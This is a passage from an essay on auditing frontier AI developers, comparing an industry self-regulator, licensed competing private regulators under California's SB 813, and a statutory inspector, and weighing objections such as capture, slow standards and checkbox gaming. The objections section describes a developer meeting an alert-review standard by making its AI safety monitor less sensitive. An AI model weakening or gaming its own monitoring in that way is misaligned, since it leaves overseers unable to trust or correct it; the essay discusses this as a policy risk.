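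AI developers could set up an industry body soon because they wouldn't need a new law, and they know which tests are hard to cheat. But a body with six members would depend on the companies whose models it tested, and if the largest left, most of its money might go too. FINRA, the US brokerage industry's self-regulator, supervises thousands of firms, so no single firm dominates it. Even that size isn't complete protection. Bernard Madoff held senior posts at FINRA's predecessor, whose examiners inspected his brokerage firm for years without uncovering his fraud. A developers' body would be safer if outsiders held most of its board seats and a government agency could overrule it, as the SEC can overrule FINRA.

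Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, proposed licensing private regulators to compete with one another. Their scheme works like this:

1. The government sets the outcome it wants, such as a maximum level of risk.
2. Private organisations apply for licences by showing that their methods would achieve it.
3. Each developer must buy oversight from one of them, which writes detailed rules and enforces them.
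4. The government checks the results and takes away the licences of regulators that fall short.

The scheme is attractive because regulators who find cheaper or better methods can win business, and officials don't have to keep up with every technical change. The nonprofit Fathom is the scheme's main political backer and the official source of SB 813, according to the state Senate's floor analysis. Fathom's *Who Evaluates the Evaluators?* argues for continuous evaluation. The bill became much weaker on its way through the legislature. A version from mid-2026 still included a state commission to set minimum and advanced safety standards, according to the California Assembly's analysis. The final law has no such commission and leaves the scheme voluntary.

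The scheme depends on officials being able to tell whether a regulator has met its target, which they can't do for rare disasters. Suppose the target is at most a 1 in 1,000 chance per year that a given developer causes a catastrophe, and lax regulators allow 1 in 100. With six developers over ten years, the chance of no catastrophe is 0.99^60, or about 55%. The lax regulators would probably keep a clean record for the decade, and developers would prefer them because they required less. Licensed regulators would work much better for frequent, countable harms, such as leaks of customer data.

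For the largest risks, the inspector that Brundage and colleagues propose looks like the better choice, because it can find bad work by repeating an audit, without waiting for a disaster. But it needs legislation. The developers could set up their industry body first and write standards that a later inspector could adopt or reject.

### Objections to building a profession

Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights group, warned Rubio-Licht that outside evaluations could end up as a "checkbox exercise". Once auditors publish a measure, developers have a reason to raise their score without improving what it is meant to track. If a standard requires a person to review 95% of the monitor's alerts within a day, a developer that falls short could hire more reviewers, or it could make the monitor less sensitive so that it raises fewer alerts. Auditors can limit this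 by choosing some measures themselves and changing them without notice, as AEF-1 already allows evaluators to do. Bogen also wants companies to be required to fix what evaluators find, since outside testers "can't change companies' behavior" on their own.

Capture is harder to prevent, because auditors need the developers' knowledge. SB 813 requires the working groups that advise on California's standards to include engineers from competing AI companies as well as AI safety experts. Engineers know which controls work, but may prefer standards that their employers already meet. Auditors who work inside a company can also grow close to it. Lilian Edwards, an emeritus law professor at Newcastle University, called embedding auditors "an absolute recipe for cultural capture", and Chiodo said a company's staff become "almost your friends". But Chiodo also said that auditors mainly need access to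 people. Rotating auditors is the obvious compromise, and it accounts for most of the extra staff in the estimate above.

Standards may also come too slowly. The PCAOB first consulted on its current rules for confirmations in 2009 and adopted them in 2023. Frontier models would go through several generations in 14 years. Brundage and colleagues suggest fixing the goals of an audit in a formal standard and keeping the methods in guidance that auditors can revise often. For example, an auditor would always have to show that the evidence is complete, but the recommended method could change every few months. This would give auditors more discretion and so more room to be lenient, which is another reason to have an inspector.

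Finally, a profession can keep competitors out. The people most able to write the first exam work for a handful of evaluators, and they would naturally test the methods they use. Economists have long complained that licences in other trades raise prices without always raising quality, and there are so few qualified people that excluding even 20 good ones would hurt. Existing firms, which have an interest in such rules, take the opposite view. In Federal News Network's *I audit tech companies for a living* (2026), Patrick Sullivan of A-LIGN argues that rules protect careful auditors from rivals who undercut them with shoddy work.

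A practical exam open to anyone, whatever their degree or employer, would keep out shoddy firms without protecting established ones. Brundage and colleagues would also let people without a certificate work on audits in limited roles, so a talented newcomer could start on a real audit under someone accountable for the result.
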